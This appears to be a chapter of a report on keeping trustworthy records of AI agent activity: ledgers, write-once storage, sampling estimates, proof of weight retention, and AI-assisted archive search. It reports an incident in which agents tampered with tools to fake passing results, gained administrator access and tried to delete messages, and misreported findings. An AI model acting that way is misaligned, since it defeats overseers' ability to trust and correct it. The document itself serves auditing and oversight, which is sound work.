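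The ledger also revealed an unintentional gap. When a model sent several commands at once, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, refused them and recorded neither the commands nor the refusal. Replies went missing in this or a similar way in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in the records showed it.

Whoever runs the ledger could falsify it too. Dai and colleagues compared their ledger with the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched exactly. A frontier developer can't use this check on its internal agents, because it is also the model provider. It would have to send copies, or at least each day's root hash, to another organisation.

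The agents in the July incident could edit some logs on the machines where they worked, but Wijk and colleagues note that these edits did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI produced by a different mechanism. Some transcripts still contained false results, because the agents had tampered with the tools whose output was recorded. Dai and colleagues tested something similar by changing failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the record, so the ledger of messages also showed passes. A log of the programs that had run, with the code each one returned to report success or failure, exposed all 11 cases. To check the figure of 3 in 40, the historian would likewise need the saved outputs of the 40 tests.

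People should not control the records of their own decisions either. If the head of research can edit the approval log, a reader has to rely on that person's honesty. Other staff should run the system that holds the log, preferably with write-once storage, which prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting a file before a set date. US rules for stockbrokers long required such storage. Write-once storage prevents later tampering, but it also preserves any record that was false or incomplete when it was saved. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that outsiders still have to trust an organisation that runs its own append-only log, which is a good reason to give a second custodian a copy.

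Write-once storage can conflict with a duty to erase personal data. The log in *aiAuthZ* handles this by chaining hashes of the contents and storing the contents separately, encrypted. Staff can then erase someone's data without causing the chain to fail verification. A later reader can still see that a decision took place and what its outcome was, but can't read the deleted text.

### Estimating how much is missing

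A reader who has an independent list of records that ought to exist can estimate how many are missing. Suppose the reader picks 100 messages at random from the list, as the METR and Redwood team did with the agents' board, and finds all 100 in the stored transcripts. If 3% of the messages were missing, the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.97^100, or about 5%, so the missing share is probably below about 3%. If two of the 100 can't be found, the best guess is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 7%. To lower the upper limit to 1%, the reader would have to check about 300 messages and find every one.

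The team found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 sampled messages and a likely author for six more. By the same calculation, anywhere from almost zero to 5% of messages could have authors missing from the transcripts, and 3% to 14% could have missing actions. The team's own estimates of what was missing are reasonable best guesses, but the sample is small enough that the true gaps could be somewhat larger.

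All these figures depend on the sampled list being complete. The team's list came from one message board, which OpenAI estimates held at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through the same software. Some agents also shared files on outside services. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system it ran on and could probably have deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed. They think it unlikely that deletions affected the copy much, but they cannot rule it out. Sampling would not reveal the loss of a message that someone had removed from both the board and the transcripts.

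Sampling is also a poor way to find one missing document. If somebody removed a crucial transcript entry, the matching message would be one of more than 70,000 on the board, and a sample of 100 would include it about once in 700 attempts. A reader looking for the approval of 7 July would do better to search for traces of it, such as a reply that quotes it, a calendar entry or a gap in the ticket numbers.

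### Proof that a model still exists

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models, but outsiders can't currently check that it has. A technique called proof of retention would let them. In the simplest version, an auditor visits while the model is still in use, generates twenty secret random numbers, and hashes each one together with the whole weights file. The auditor leaves with only the numbers and the hashes. Each year the auditor sends the developer one of the numbers and asks for the matching hash. The developer can't calculate it without the complete file, and the answer reveals nothing about the weights. Each number must stay secret until it is used, because a developer who knew all twenty in advance could save the answers and delete the model. More advanced versions don't run out of questions and allow anyone to check the answers.

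The proof would also succeed for a file containing two terabytes of zeros, so the auditor has to load the file at the start and confirm that it behaves like the model people are using. A developer could also delete the file after a check, although the next check would expose this. A successful proof also doesn't mean that anyone can still run the model. OpenAI encrypted the main model from the July incident, and an outsider could verify that the encrypted file exists without learning whether anybody still has the key.

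### Opening the files decades later

Files can be hard to read even after a few weeks. Agents in the July incident posted files to the board in hundreds or thousands of fragments. About a month later, Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 of these files and decoded 4,489. The other 1,366 appeared incomplete or corrupted.

Over several decades, the software that opens a file may also become unavailable. Archives can reduce this risk by converting transcripts and chats to plain text, with a note explaining what each field means. Conversion changes a file's hash, so the archive should keep the original and also record who converted it, when, and with which program.

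Lost encryption keys are a more serious problem because nobody may be able to repair the damage. A hash check doesn't detect the problem, since an encrypted file can be unaltered and still impossible to open. The blood-testing company Theranos kept patients' results in a custom database, and in 2018 federal prosecutors subpoenaed a copy. According to a case summary by the law firm Sidley, they received an encrypted copy on 27 August with a password but without the private key also needed to open it. Only one employee knew the key. By 31 August the company had begun dismantling the original database and had left the building that housed it. Prosecutors tried for two months to open their copy, and learned only in late 2020 that nobody had the key.

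Even with the key, the copy might not have been usable. While preparing it, a Theranos employee had described the database to a company lawyer as a "whole system with layers of applications and data", and warned that the data alone might not be enough. The lawyer answered that a database "inconvenient for outsiders" was not Theranos's problem. The founder, Elizabeth Holmes, later argued that the lost data might have helped her defence against fraud charges. The judge rejected the argument in 2021, partly because the government had never had a usable copy.

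An archive should open each deposit on its own computers before the developer retires the original. For a model, someone would load the weights, run saved prompts and compare the answers with the saved answers. The people who guard the weights would have to repeat this test every few years, because the chips and software a model needs can go out of production long before its embargo ends.

### When AI reads the archive

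Hardly anyone will read an archive of several million pages, so AI systems will do most of the searching. Dai and colleagues gave three models a set of agent records, some with one careful alteration. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each flagged 49% of the altered records, but also flagged 5% and 20% of the unaltered ones, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records and 42% of the unaltered ones. A human panel flagged 37% of the altered records. Newer models may do better, but a careful alteration leaves few clues for any reader.

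The models' estimates of how well they could support their answers were also too high. Between 4% and 15% of the passages they quoted were not in the material.

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents in the July inquiry that wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team had time to read only a little of some parts. The table lists known mistakes and checks that would probably catch similar ones.

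| What went wrong | What would catch it |
|---|---|
| An agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart | Compare the number of records in the chart with the number supplied |
| An agent reported invented differences between two sets of transcripts | Require a quotation for every claim, and have an ordinary program confirm that it is in the source |
| A search for deception missed the faked tool results, and a later search for fakes missed some of them | Plant known examples and count how many the search finds |
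| A search found the authors of 3 out of 15 messages, and a more detailed one by OpenAI found 6 | Repeat the search with another method before calling a record missing |
| An agent played down a malicious submission to Hugging Face, and a second agent suggested that the first had been too harsh | Use a model from another developer, and have a person read the original |

The team tested its method by hiding times that appeared in the transcripts, estimating them from the surrounding entries, and comparing the estimates with the actual times. Over about 139,000 tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the method is probably less accurate in the long stretches between them.

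Planted examples can also show how much a search has missed. Suppose an investigator hides 50 invented warnings among a developer's messages, and the AI finds 40 of them along with 80 real ones. The AI is catching about four-fifths of the warnings, so there are probably around 100 real ones in all. The investigator can look for the other 20 by reading a random sample of the messages the AI marked irrelevant. The estimate will be too low if the real warnings are harder to spot than the planted ones, as they might be if staff were careful about what they wrote.
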